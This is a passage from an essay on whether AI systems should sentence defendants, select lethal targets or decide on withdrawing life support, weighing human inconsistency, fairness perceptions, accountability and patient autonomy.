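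The best argument against reserving sentencing for human judges is that they are inconsistent. Huq reports that after the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply, and nearly doubled in some districts. Two thieves with the same record may serve different terms because they were assigned different judges. A program could reduce this inconsistency without passing sentence. For example, it could show a judge the range of sentences for similar crimes after she has written down a provisional term and her reasons.

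In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the result. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent, since a score that never changes a sentence can't improve one. A court could avoid the problem by limiting the score to specific questions, such as whether someone needs supervision after release, and not using it to judge blame.

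People tend to think human judges are fairer than AI judges. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found this when they asked Americans to rate legal proceedings led by one or the other. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could follow. The preference also seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the judge had understood the person. If so, much of it could fade as machines improve, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may one day call for AI to make governmental decisions. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests that adding a human overseer may not be enough to make an algorithm seem fairer. But perceptions of fairness can't settle whether a machine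 should sentence anyone, because a defendant may think a biased judge is fair if the judge is polite.

### Lethal force

Weapons that choose human targets might one day tell soldiers from civilians better than frightened 19-year-olds in combat do, which would answer the objection that they are too inaccurate. Holding a commander responsible for each use of such a weapon would partly answer the objection that no one is accountable, if meaningful human control existed in practice.

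Other reasons would remain for leaving the decision to shoot to human beings. A soldier who sees an enemy washing in a river may decide not to shoot, although the laws of war would allow it. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that wants to give such an order has to worry that they will. A machine might refuse as well, but only if its makers built it to and its owners didn't remove that ability.

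Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, takes seriously the idea that a human role keeps killing from becoming too easy. An officer who spends two minutes on each target can approve at most 30 an hour, while a fully automatic fleet of drones has no such limit. This reason for keeping a human role grows stronger as machines improve, because better weapons are more tempting to use. It doesn't apply to a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because nobody could decide in time and the target is not a person.

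The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so any limit has to come from armed forces or from agreements between states. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The White House's written account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 was narrower but more definite, affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

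Requiring a person to be "involved" is also a weak standard. An officer who has five seconds to approve each target meets it, as does a Nevada referee who has five minutes to make a ruling. A useful agreement would have to specify what the officer must know, how long she has to decide and whether she can refuse.

### Withdrawing life support

Suppose Teresa's father is on a ventilator and can no longer speak. A program may predict better than his doctors whether he will wake up. They should use it if it has proved reliable, though its reliability is as hard to check here as it was for the order to stop resuscitation. But the prediction doesn't settle what to do, because some people would want to be kept alive for a 5% chance of waking up severely disabled, while others would dread it.

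The most important consideration here is that it is his life. Nobody is judging him, so mercy and changing places have little bearing. If he left instructions, doctors should normally follow them. If he named Teresa to decide for him, her authority comes from his choice, not from her skill at guessing.

That distinction would matter if a program trained on 40 years of his letters could guess his wishes better than Teresa can. She would have good reason to read its prediction, and to think again if it surprised her. She might also remember that he wrote bravely to friends and talked differently at home. The hospital shouldn't let the program overrule her just because it guesses better on average, since he never gave it that power.

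He could have given the program that power, though. If he had understood what it did and signed a statement asking doctors to follow it so that his daughter would not have to decide, a rule that always reserved the decision for a human being would override his wishes. The doctors would still have to make sure that he had meant it, that the letters given to the program were his, and that nothing he said later had changed his instructions.
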